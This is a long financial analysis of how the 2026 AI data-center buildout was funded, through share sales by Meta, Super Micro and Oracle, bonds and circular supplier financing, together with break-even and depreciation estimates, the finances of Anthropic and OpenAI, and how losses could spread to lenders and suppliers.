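Meta's October share sale gives some idea of who buys. Investors ordered about five times as many ordinary shares as were on offer, according to 金融界's *Meta(META.US)250亿美元股票发行获约5倍超额认购 拟总计筹资980亿美元加码AI* (2026). More than half went to long-term investors and existing shareholders. The 15 largest buyers took about 70% of the $25 billion, an average of nearly $1.2 billion each. Only a limited number of institutions can invest that much, and hyperscalers presumably approach the same ones each time they raise money.

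### What index changes and lock-ups did to prices

There is little evidence on index buying. Marvell's shares rose about 5% in after-hours trading on June 5 on news that it would join the S&P 500, according to NiftyTrader. But they had fallen more than 16% at one point that day, so some of the gain may have been a rebound. Marvell was also already a large listed company, so its gain is a poor guide to how index funds would affect a newly listed company with a small float.

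SpaceX is a better test of lock-ups. Its largest fall, 37% between mid-June and mid-July, came before insiders could sell. Investors knew the release dates, so some may have sold early to get out before insiders did. But the share price had risen by more than half in a few days and could easily have fallen anyway.

The 9% fall on October 22 looks more like supply pressure, since it came on the day of the largest release. The shares lost another 8.7% over the last five trading days of the month, but other technology shares also fell that week, so the release doesn't explain the whole loss. The price then rose 4.6% to $140.91 on November 2, according to the prices listed with StockStory's *Why Oracle (ORCL) shares are getting obliterated today* (2026).

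By December 4 the float had grown roughly sevenfold since the IPO, and the shares were 2% below the IPO price. The added shares may have kept the price from recovering, but they evidently didn't make it collapse.

### Did share sales cause the technology sell-off of June 5?

The Nasdaq Composite fell 4.2% on Friday, June 5, and the S&P 500 fell 2.6%. It was the Nasdaq's worst day since the shock over President Trump's tariffs in April 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Meta's shares dropped 5.5% after the Financial Times reported that the company was considering a share sale worth tens of billions of dollars. Meta hadn't hired banks and might not go ahead with the sale.

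There were several other explanations:

- US employers had added 172,000 jobs in May, more than twice what economists had forecast. Investors put the chance of a Federal Reserve rate increase in 2026 at 70%, according to Moon (2026), in *Nasdaq tumbles 4% as blowout jobs report stokes rate-hike fears*.
- Investors had worried all week that the AI boom might not last. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, also mentioned concern over a revenue forecast from Broadcom.
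- Hopes for a peace deal in the Middle East were fading, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as chips slide* (2026).

Chipmakers fell the most. Micron lost 13.3%, Broadcom 7.9% and Nvidia 6.2%, while almost half the companies in the S&P 500 rose, according to CTV News. An oversupply of shares alone doesn't explain this pattern well. Chipmakers would have received much of the money that Meta raised, yet all three fell further than Meta. A general shortage of buyers should also have pushed down more of the market.

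The rate explanation has a similar weakness, because higher interest rates affect nearly every company, although they tend to hurt expensive shares most, since more of the price depends on profits many years away. An index of semiconductor shares was up 74% for the year, so chipmakers had the most to lose from any doubt about AI.

The prospect of a share sale probably explains part of Meta's fall, but the jobs report and doubts about chip demand better explain Friday's fall in the rest of the market. Investors might still have sold chip shares to pay for SpaceX's, as Green's argument implies. But technology shares recovered on Monday, June 8, when SpaceX was still taking orders and its IPO was four days away, and nothing had happened over the weekend to remove any fear of that sale.

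### Super Micro's $7 billion plan

Super Micro Computer, which builds AI servers, was the first to follow Alphabet. On June 9 it announced $5 billion of underwritten sales and a $2 billion at-the-market program, according to Sharecast News' *Super Micro shares fall sharply on plans to raise $7bn* (2026). It had received about $39 billion of orders in recent weeks and needed to buy components before its customers paid.

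The structure resembled Alphabet's, but Super Micro was a far smaller company. Its $7 billion came to nearly 40% of its market value, compared with just under 2% for Alphabet's $84.75 billion, TheStreet Pro calculated. Super Micro's shares fell nearly 28% in one session, according to Asianet Newsable's *SMCI Stock Back In The Spotlight After Super Micro Prices Equity Offering*. The drop erased almost $7 billion of market value, about as much as the company hoped to raise.

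As with Alphabet, dilution alone can't explain the fall. Investors may have doubted that the orders would be profitable or that $7 billion would be enough. Supermicro (2026) also warned in its pricing announcement that customers could cancel or delay all of the orders.

Super Micro sold 45.5 million shares at $27.50 and $3.75 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock with a 7% dividend. It cut the at-the-market program to $1.25 billion so that the total would stay at $7 billion if the underwriters used all their options. The preferred stock will convert into between 114 million and 136 million ordinary shares in 2029, not counting any preferred stock sold through those options.

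The orders did bring in revenue. Super Micro's sales in the third quarter were $19.9 billion, four times as much as a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Supermicro Q1 FY27 net sales $19.9B vs $5.0B a year ago* (2026). Net income was 9.5 times as high, but diluted earnings per share were only 6.7 times as high, at $1.75. The gap implies that the diluted share count rose about 40%, though some of the increase may come from older convertible debt. Shareholders gave up a large part of the company, but earnings per share still rose sharply. Fast growth was still expensive to fund, and operations used $434 million of cash in the quarter.

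### Oracle's two share sales

Oracle finished its $20 billion at-the-market program between June and August, EconoTimes reported. On November 2 it sold another 86.2 million shares at $116 each, for about $10 billion, along with its $10 billion of bonds.

The shares fell 8.8% that day to $119.22, which left them about 39% lower for the year, according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文为AI扩张筹资200亿美元，股价却跌近9%* (2026). That implies a price of around $195 at the start of the year, when Oracle could have raised $10 billion by selling about 51 million shares. At $119.22, it needed to sell about two-thirds more. Oracle had $125 billion in notes and other borrowings at the end of August, so it wasn't in a good position to wait.

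Oracle's shares rose about 6% the next day. Moadel (2026), in *Oracle Rallies 6% as $20 Billion Stock and Bond Sale Clears Funding Overhang*, attributed this to relief that the sale was over. Five days before the sale, Oracle had capped new financing from the capital markets, excluding refinancing, at $20 billion through its 2030 fiscal year, and the sale used the whole amount. If Oracle keeps to the limit, it will sell no more new shares for several years and will rely on customers' advance payments, hardware that customers supply and credit from vendors.

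That relief was probably not the only cause of the rally, since CoreWeave rose 7% and Microsoft 2% on the same day. The rally had also faded by November 25, when Oracle's shares were at around $109, about 6% below the $116 offer price, according to Prior's *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Investors Who Bought The November Share Offering Are Now Underwater* (2026).

### Meta's plan for up to $97.5 billion

On October 26, Meta announced its first sale of new stock since 2013, according to *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026). The plan had three parts, and Meta enlarged the first a day later.

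| Part | Amount | When Meta gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Class A shares, through forward sales | $25bn, up from $22.5bn | By November 19, 2027 |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | $12.5bn | When the sale closes |
| At-the-market program for new Class C shares | Up to $60bn | Gradually, from early 2027 at the earliest |

In a forward sale, a company agrees on a price now but delivers the shares and collects the cash later. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley agreed to supply 40 million Meta shares to the underwriters, who sold them to investors at $625 each. The banks could borrow those shares from existing owners. When the agreements settle, Meta will issue new shares to the banks and receive about $24.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026). The banks can use the new shares to replace any they borrowed.

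Meta can therefore wait until it needs the cash, and its share count doesn't rise until then. But investors had to absorb the additional 40 million shares in October. The arrangement also means that most of the $97.5 billion couldn't pay for data centers in 2026.

The Class C shares will have no votes, so Meta can sell them without weakening the control of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who holds shares with extra votes. If Meta sold the entire $97.5 billion at $625 a share, it would add about 156 million shares to the roughly 2.5 billion it already has. That increase of about 6% is around three times the dilution in Alphabet's plan. Meta also planned to give underwriters an option to buy another $1.9 billion of the convertible stock.

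Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom expressed non-binding interest in buying up to $5 billion of Meta's offering between them. Like the suppliers that later bought Anthropic's shares, they want their customers to keep spending. In MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026), Ryan Lee of the fund provider Direxion said money was becoming scarce for hyperscalers because so few investors could provide it on this scale. If he is right, purchases by suppliers partly reflect limits on ordinary demand, although Meta's order book showed no shortage in October.

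Meta's shares fell 1.9% on the day it announced the sale, much less than in June, when the press had only reported a smaller one. By October investors had seen Meta's cash flow turn negative and had good reason to expect a share sale.

### How much of a discount did buyers need?

The published discounts overstate how difficult some of these sales were, because they include the fall in the share price after the announcement. The table separates that fall from the rest of the discount. Super Micro's figures are estimates based on its reported share price.

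| Company | Offer price | Compared with the close before the announcement | Compared with the last close before buyers received their shares' final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $27.50 | About −31% | About −5% |
| Oracle | $116 | −11.2% | −2.7% |
| Meta | $625 | −2.7% | −0.8% |

After the market reacted to the news, buyers needed only a small extra discount. That reaction was much larger for Super Micro and Oracle, which had weaker finances, than for Meta. Investors apparently reacted more to each company's need for money than to the total number of new shares.

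From June to November, investors bought about $290 billion of ordinary and convertible shares in public sales by SpaceX, Anthropic, Alphabet, Oracle, Meta and Super Micro, and another $36 billion in private placements by Anthropic and Alphabet. These figures exclude Meta's convertible stock. On November 3, before Anthropic's IPO, the S&P 500 was still about 2.7% above its June 5 close, though it might have risen more without the new shares. The index fell sharply on November 5, for reasons that had little to do with the share sales.

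More shares are coming. Meta can start selling its Class C shares in early 2027, Alphabet had as much as $27.6 billion left in its program at the end of September, and OpenAI still plans to list. The SpaceX shares that stay locked up into 2027 are worth about another $1 trillion.

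## Will AI earn enough to repay the investors?

AI companies can have plenty of customers and still overbuild, which means building so many data centers that customers won't pay enough to cover the costs. This can happen even if every company plans sensibly, because several may be building for the same customers. If a market can support ten data centers and four companies each build four, either six stand empty or the companies have to compete on price to fill all 16. Owners with little debt or another source of income can wait for demand to catch up, while the rest default or sell their data centers cheaply.

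The three people quoted in *Wall Street Is Rushing to Fund the AI Bonanza* disagreed about this risk, partly because they were judging different things. David Lefkowitz, head of US equities at UBS Global Wealth Management, was the most optimistic and thought recent signals had given investors more confidence in the returns. The bond analyst Jordan Chalfin said the risk "isn't going away" but thought spreads generally reflected it. Ayako Yoshioka of the wealth manager Wealth Enhancement expected overbuilding and a fall in share prices, though not yet.

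All three could be right, because a company can make every payment to its bondholders even as its shareholders lose half their money. Yoshioka's view is the hardest to act on, since an investor who expects a boom and then a fall has to know when to sell.

By December, each view had some support. Anthropic made a larger second-quarter profit than forecast, probably one of the signals Lefkowitz had in mind, but then had an operating loss. No hyperscaler had defaulted, but spreads on AI companies' bonds had risen, so investors who bought in June earned less for the risk than later buyers did. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest in more than three years on December 4, while Anthropic's were near their highest since its IPO.

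### How much revenue does $670 billion of spending need?

The Journal's figure of $670 billion for four companies' 2026 spending is a good starting point, even though their plans later grew. The estimate below makes these assumptions:

- Servers, including the chips, make up 60% of the cost ($402 billion), as in Alphabet's budget. Buildings, power and networking equipment make up the other $268 billion.
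- The servers last six years and everything else lasts 20.
- Electricity, staff and repairs cost 5% of the original investment each year, or $33.5 billion.
- Investors want a return of 10% a year before tax.
- Revenue starts at once and stays level.

The yearly payment that recovers a cost and earns a return works like a mortgage payment. For a cost C, a return r and a life of n years, it is C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n). This comes to $92 billion a year for the servers and $31 billion for the buildings and other equipment. Including running costs, the owners need about $157 billion of revenue a year.

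If the servers last only three years, the payment for them rises to $162 billion and the total to $227 billion. The table also shows the results for other returns and a longer server life.

| Return investors want | Servers last 3 years | Servers last 6 years | Servers last 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $203bn | $134bn | $112bn |
| 10% | $227bn | $157bn | $135bn |
| 15% | $252bn | $183bn | $161bn |

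At a 10% return, cutting the life of the servers from six years to three adds $70 billion a year to the revenue needed, while extending it to nine reduces that revenue by only $22 billion. So the owners would lose more if the skeptics are right that chips have short lives than they would gain if chips last unusually long.

The estimate is generous in some ways. Networking equipment won't last 20 years, and data centers don't earn anything while under construction. If revenue starts a year late, the owners need another $12 billion a year. But not all of the $670 billion is for AI, since Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses.

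This is the revenue needed for a single year's spending. Melissa Otto of the research firm Visible Alpha expected large technology companies to spend $1.5 trillion over 2026 and 2027, according to S&P Global's *GenAI companies eye public markets after record private fundraises* (2026). By the same method, that spending would require about $350 billion of revenue a year if servers last six years, or about $510 billion if they last three.

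### How long do AI chips keep earning?

The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, thinks the largest technology companies overstate their profits by assuming in their accounts that their chips will last longer than they will. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, according to *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026). If he is right, their combined profits will be overstated by an average of about $59 billion a year, which is less than a third of Microsoft's annual operating profit alone, at its third-quarter rate. But Burry made the estimate in November 2025, and companies have since raised their spending plans, so the same reasoning would now give a larger figure.

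Chips don't seem to wear out quickly. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft retired its V100s after eight. A widely repeated failure rate of 9% a year comes from a Meta training run with 16,384 chips, but Zeoli points out that Meta counted interruptions, most of which a restart can fix. At an American university computing center, the replacement rate was 0.36% a year for one type of Nvidia chip and 0.82% for a newer type. Those chips may have run under easier conditions than chips in a commercial data center, and the newer type had been running for less than five months.

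A working chip can stop being worth its electricity and space once newer chips do the same job more cheaply. Zeoli argues that chips earn most of their money early, while companies spread the cost evenly over the chips' lives. If a chip's earnings fall by 30% each year, it makes about three-quarters of its six-year earnings in the first three years, but the company has recorded only half of its cost as an expense by then. Profits therefore look too high at first and too low later, even if six years is the right estimate of the chip's life.

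Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, doesn't find the companies' estimates unreasonable either, but criticizes two accounting rules. US rules don't require a company to split equipment into parts with different lives. And when a company changes its estimate of how long equipment will last, it corrects depreciation only for future years. For example, a company that expects a $600 chip to last six years deducts $100 a year from its profits. If it realizes after three years that the chip has only one year left, it deducts the remaining $300 in that year and leaves earlier profits unchanged.

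Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, says that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal replies that old chips can still work even if the accounting is wrong or the investment earns too little. Whether the investment earns enough matters more to investors, because changing the depreciation schedule affects reported profit but not cash. Replacing chips early does cost cash, though, and most of the hyperscalers already had negative free cash flow.

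### What have customers paid Anthropic and OpenAI?

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss*). In June 2026, the company expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million (The Next Web, *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*). Its actual revenue for the quarter was $11.6 billion, and its profit was $974 million.

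| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: revenue | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Anthropic: operating result | +$1.0bn | −$0.6bn |
| Anthropic: adjusted operating result | +$2.2bn | +$2.5bn |
| OpenAI: revenue | About $6.7bn | $10.0bn |
| OpenAI: adjusted operating result | −$10.1bn | −$10.9bn |

The adjusted results leave out pay in shares, and Anthropic's also leave out a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Anthropic's third-quarter loss came mainly from computing bought at short notice, as Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That computing cost $5 billion, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元同比增长1127% 调整后营业利润24.63亿美元* (2026). Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

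Anthropic's net losses look much worse, at $104 billion for the first nine months, but about $94 billion of that was an accounting charge. The company had issued notes that convert into its shares, and the notes became more valuable as the shares did. Anthropic had to record that increase as a loss, although it paid nothing. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

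Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Some slowdown is inevitable at that size. The company added $5.4 billion in the third quarter, not much less than the $6.9 billion it added in the second. Price cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that its third-quarter revenue had almost tripled from a year earlier, but it still lost more than a dollar for every dollar of sales. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) put its share-based pay at $2.6 billion, which brings the operating loss to $13.5 billion.

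OpenAI's sales then stalled, and it ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Annualized revenue is a projection that combines income from active subscriptions with an estimate of a year's usage based on recent data, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figure in October was $20 billion lower than what it had told investors a month before.

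If annualized revenue stays at $50 billion through December, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion. That would be 25% more than in the third quarter, so the next results could show healthy growth even though sales would have been flat since September.

The two companies calculate revenue differently, so comparisons between them are rough. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company that sells this way might count the customer's whole payment or only what remains after the marketplace takes its cut.

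### Can Anthropic afford what it has promised to buy?

By the end of September, Anthropic had promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Leases with Google and Broadcom made up nearly a third of this, and deals with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX were each worth more than $100 billion, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). Purchase commitments, which include equipment for its own data centers, had grown from $55 billion to about $314 billion in nine months. A draft prospectus listed $518 billion of computing commitments, most of which Anthropic couldn't cancel, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026).

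If Anthropic spread the $895.4 billion evenly over ten years, it would pay about $90 billion a year. Its revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter, and it spent 58% of that on computing and infrastructure. To pay $90 billion a year without raising that share, it would need annual revenue of about $154 billion, 2.3 times the third-quarter rate.

That looks achievable for a company that grew 47% in one quarter, but Anthropic has to keep its promises even if revenue falls. Most customers pay for what they use and can cut back at any time. The top five accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, so losing even one could hurt. Even before its IPO, though, Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could get through a bad year or two.

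### How much of the money comes from users?

Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic $100. Anthropic pays $58 of that to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company spends $30 of the $58 on chips. Anthropic, the cloud company and the chipmaker report total revenue of $188, but only $100 came from a user. Every supply chain works this way, and it is fine as long as the user's payment covers the costs.

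The risk is greater when an AI company pays its suppliers with investors' money, especially if the suppliers are also the investors. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, called this circular financing in its June 2026 annual report, according to Fortune (2026). A hyperscaler buys a stake in an AI developer, which promises to buy computing from the hyperscaler for years. The hyperscaler can then report growing orders before any user has paid for anything.

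OpenAI relied heavily on investors' money in 2025. It had costs of $34 billion and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Its revenue was $13.07 billion, which was less than it paid Microsoft and covered 38% of its costs. By the third quarter of 2026, revenue covered about 48% of its costs excluding pay in shares. Anthropic's revenue covered 97% of its operating costs, so users paid for nearly all the computing it bought from its investors.

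Cloud revenue is weaker evidence of demand than it looks. Microsoft's cloud growth accelerated in the third quarter, but reported cloud revenue combines sales to ordinary businesses and AI developers. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs alone were almost $8 billion higher in that quarter than a year earlier, and much of the increase became revenue for cloud companies. The hyperscalers' huge backlogs also include spending promised by Anthropic and OpenAI.

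Even Anthropic's revenue may not all come from end users. Some customers build products on its Claude models, and the start-ups among them may be paying with venture capital.

For hyperscalers to break even on one year of spending, AI developers would need an estimated $271 billion a year from users, assuming they rented all of the new capacity and spent 58% of their revenue on it, as Anthropic did. If the servers lasted only three years, developers would need $391 billion. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue in the third quarter was about $108 billion at an annual rate, up almost $90 billion in 12 months. Breaking even on one year of hyperscaler spending would therefore take about three times that increase, or more than four times if the servers lasted only three years.

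The real requirement is lower because the hyperscalers use many of the chips themselves. Meta rents none of its computing to outsiders, so its chips have to pay off mainly through advertising. If AI developers used only half of the capacity and servers lasted six years, the developers would need about $136 billion more from users. At the recent pace, that would take about a year and a half of growth, but the hyperscalers expect to spend more in 2027. Growth therefore has to speed up, and OpenAI's lack of growth in the autumn is a bad sign.

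### Railroads in the 1850s and telecoms in the 1990s

Both earlier booms left useful networks behind, and both cost many investors a lot of money.

| | US railroads, 1850s | US telecoms, late 1990s | AI buildout, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Track grew from about 9,000 to 30,000 miles in ten years | Companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than they could use | More than $670bn in one year, about 2% of US output |
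| Funding | Shares and bonds, many sold to Europeans, plus government aid and land | Bonds, bank loans, shares and credit from equipment makers | Older businesses' cash, then bonds, shares, private credit and suppliers' support |
| Investors | Several railroads failed in the Panic of 1857 | Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, wiping out their shareholders | Large falls in some share prices, but no hyperscaler has defaulted |
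| Assets | Trains ran on the routes for generations | Much of the cable lay unused for years, and later owners bought it cheaply | Chips lose value in years, buildings and power connections in decades |

The Journal found that the AI buildout is larger than the railroad expansion relative to the economy, but it compared one year of AI spending with a boom that lasted much longer. The cloud giants were expected to spend about 40% of their revenue on capital projects in 2026, a larger share than telecom companies spent in the 1990s, according to an article quoted in *Update on the AI spending boom* (2026).

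The railroads show that a technology can succeed while its investors lose money. A railroad had to buy land and lay track before it could sell a ticket, and rival lines often competed for the same traffic. When a railroad failed, its creditors could keep running trains on its track. AI data centers also have high upfront costs, and rival companies are building them for the same customers.

The comparison fails because a railroad or a fiber-optic cable would still be useful if demand took ten years to arrive, but chips would not. Under the break-even estimate's assumptions, the $402 billion of servers would be worthless after six years, while the buildings and other equipment would have about $188 billion of their cost left to recover. If demand for AI arrives five years late, whoever buys the data centers cheaply will also have to buy new chips.

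The AI buildout most closely resembles the telecoms boom in that suppliers are funding their own customers. Cisco, which made networking equipment, lent money to companies that bought its products. Many defaulted in the bust, and Cisco wrote off hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). The blog argues that today's deals are different because many are between large companies. But the amounts are much larger too, and company size alone doesn't protect a supplier. Broadcom could owe up to about $72 billion on its guarantees for Anthropic's chips.

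The hyperscalers have large profits from other businesses, so the telecom companies of 1999 are a poor comparison for them. S&P Global quotes Otto as saying that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all have much less debt than equity. CoreWeave and the data-center developers look more like those telecom companies, since they have little other income to pay their debts with. Demand also differed, since much telecom cable carried no traffic during the boom, while Anthropic was paying extra for computing in 2026 because it couldn't get enough.

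### The case for and against

The best argument for the buildout is that businesses keep buying more. More than half of the Fortune 500 each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September. The number of businesses spending over $1 million a year with Anthropic doubled between February and April, to more than 1,000, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. PitchBook (2026), a research firm, estimated in June that existing customers would spend at least 40% more each year. At that rate, it would take about two and a half years for those customers alone to bring Anthropic's revenue to the $154 billion its commitments seem to require. Margins should also improve as its cheaper long-term computing comes online.

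This argument depends on customers finding the tools worth their cost. PitchBook made its estimate before Anthropic published its prospectus. Annual growth of 40% is also a lot to expect from a customer that already spends millions. Some organizations had pulled back because heavy use got expensive, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. Price cuts make AI more affordable, but developers then have to sell more to earn the same revenue.

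The strongest skeptical argument is that even if AI satisfies its users, competition could lower prices so much that they get most of the benefit, leaving too little for the companies that paid for the chips. OpenAI cut prices aggressively in 2026, and its revenue still stalled in the autumn. Anthropic's $600 million in price cuts was small compared with its growth, so competition had not seriously harmed it by September.

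*Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin published in January 2026, found that the boom could last only if AI firms met high earnings expectations, and that share prices had risen far above the level implied by debt markets. Investors can therefore lose money even if AI companies become profitable, because the profits may be too small to justify the price they paid for their shares.

The evidence so far supports Anthropic's spending better than OpenAI's, and the hyperscalers' spending better than that of companies with no business besides AI. It doesn't yet show that users will pay enough to cover everything under construction. Investors seemed to make similar distinctions on December 4, when CoreWeave fell 11.8% during the day's trading on news that OpenAI had missed a target, while Anthropic fell only 1%, according to AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026).

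## How would losses spread if the buildout disappointed?

If users don't pay enough for AI, leases, loans and guarantees determine who bears the loss on data centers already built. These contracts can pass the loss from one company to another, and some of it may reach savers who never chose to invest in AI.

### From a missed payment to landlords and lenders

Suppose an AI developer rents computing from an AI cloud company for $1 billion a year. The cloud company pays $500 million of that to the lenders behind its chips, $200 million in rent to the owner of the data center and $100 million for electricity and staff. The owner uses $120 million of the rent to pay interest to its bondholders. If the AI developer runs out of money and nobody else has cash to spare, the missed payments look like this:

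| Who misses a payment | Who doesn't get paid | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | AI cloud company | $1,000m |
| AI cloud company | Chip lenders | $500m |
| AI cloud company | Data-center owner | $200m |
| Data-center owner | Bondholders | $120m |

These missed payments add up to $1.82 billion, although only $1 billion of income has disappeared. Adding up every company's exposure to AI exaggerates the possible loss in the same way. But each missed payment can also cause a bankruptcy, and idle equipment and forced sales then add new losses.

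Losses stop spreading when they reach someone who can absorb them. If the cloud company finds another customer at 80% of the old price, it can still pay its lenders, landlord and running costs, so only its shareholders lose money. At 60%, it can't cover all of those payments, and the losses spread beyond its shareholders.

A stronger company may also have promised to cover the payments. The US Federal Reserve first examined such promises closely in its Financial Stability Report of November 13, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It found that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle had together signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started. They also had more than $2 trillion of residual-value guarantees like Broadcom's and take-or-pay contracts, which require a buyer to pay for a minimum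 amount whether it needs it or not.

These promises protect a developer's lenders by shifting the loss to a large technology company. That company's exposure can therefore be bigger than its balance sheet suggests, as the Fed warned, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

The $3 trillion counts payments due many years from now at their full amount, and it is not a forecast of losses. If the companies paid it evenly over 15 years, it would be worth about $2.1 trillion today at a 5% interest rate. They also get data centers, chips and power for much of the money, and they owe nothing on a guarantee if the customer pays.

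The Bank of England's figure for the hyperscalers is slightly more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that it is higher than the Fed's mainly because it includes debt the companies have already issued. The seven companies in the Fed's count had roughly $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets, and adding that would bring the Fed's figure to a similar total.

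### Why suppliers fund their own customers

In circular financing, suppliers fund their own customers by investing in them, lending to them or guaranteeing their debts. In 2026, Nvidia and Amazon backed OpenAI this way. Anthropic's suppliers bought its shares, and one of them, Broadcom, also guaranteed debt for its chips. Nvidia offers to guarantee up to 25% of the residual value in some chip financings, according to MacroMicro, a financial-data company. If that means 25% of the original price, the maximum guarantee on chips that cost $10 billion would be $2.5 billion, and Nvidia would owe $1.5 billion if they sold for $1 billion.

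The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed 14 circular deals made since 2023. Suppliers and other investors had provided customers with about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). Even if the customers spent all $950 billion on those commitments, they would need another $450 billion from users or new investors to meet them, and they would also have to repay the $650 billion of debt.

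Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit before tax. If the developer then fails, the chipmaker writes off its $10 billion stake, but its overall loss is only the $3 billion it spent making the chips.

The chipmaker's shareholders could lose far more. If they expected that $7 billion profit every year and valued the company at 25 times its profit, the sale added $175 billion to its market value, most of which could disappear. Circular financing therefore threatens a chipmaker's share price more than its ability to pay its debts.

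The best defense of these deals is that suppliers know more about demand than anyone else. They see orders months ahead and can tell whether customers are using what they bought. Their stakes are also small compared with the cash their businesses bring in:

| Supplier | Promised or guaranteed | Cash from operations | Time needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to $55bn for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 | $168bn a year | 4 months |
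| Alphabet | $98.5bn of other companies' payments | $174bn a year | 7 months |
| Broadcom | Up to about $72bn for Anthropic's chips | $10.5bn a quarter | 21 months |

This defense works better for Amazon and Alphabet than for Broadcom. But both hyperscalers were already spending more cash than their operations brought in, so they would have to borrow or cut other spending to cover a large loss. Suppliers also get some of their cash from the customers they back.

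Knowing the demand doesn't remove the conflict of interest either. The chipmaker in the example can lose up to $7 billion of its $10 billion investment and still break even, so it may fund a customer that an independent investor would reject. A supplier's investment is therefore weak evidence that a customer is sound.

### From cancelled orders to chipmakers, builders and power companies

The hyperscalers could protect their cash by building less, but their suppliers would lose sales. The hyperscalers other than Oracle planned to spend about $730 billion in 2026. A 20% cut would reduce suppliers' orders by about $146 billion a year. If the cut were divided in the same proportions as Alphabet's budget, makers of chips and servers would lose about $88 billion, and construction firms and makers of other equipment would lose about $58 billion.

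A cut of that size equals roughly 0.4% of US output. The effect on the US economy would be smaller at first because foreign factories make many of the chips. It could grow later if American suppliers cut jobs and their own investment.

Suppliers can suffer even if their customers don't cut spending. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, $92 billion more than in 2025. If it spends the same amount in 2027, its suppliers' combined sales to Amazon will stop growing, and shares in a chipmaker could fall sharply if investors were expecting rapid growth.

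Signed contracts would slow the spread of losses. A power company with a take-or-pay contract still gets its minimum payment if a data center needs less electricity than expected, so the hyperscaler bears that loss. A builder without a contract for its next project has no such protection. A utility that has built a power line for a data center that never opens may try to recover the cost from its other customers.

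Share prices on November 5, when investors feared new limits on data centers, fit this pattern. AMD fell 17.3%, Nvidia 9.3% and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, 7.5%, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost only 2% to 4%. When a hyperscaler can't build a data center, its suppliers lose the sale, but it keeps the money it would have spent. AMD fell so much more than Nvidia that something specific to AMD probably contributed.

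### Who holds the debt?

The Fed found that by October, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026, about five times as much as in all of 2023. This was about 31% of all investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. It estimated that more than $1.1 trillion of such public debt was outstanding, but it couldn't fully measure private loans.

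The Bank of England's percentage is much lower. It expected hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, around 8% of investment-grade issuance, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It counted only hyperscalers' bonds and compared them with a worldwide total, which probably includes banks, the largest bond issuers.

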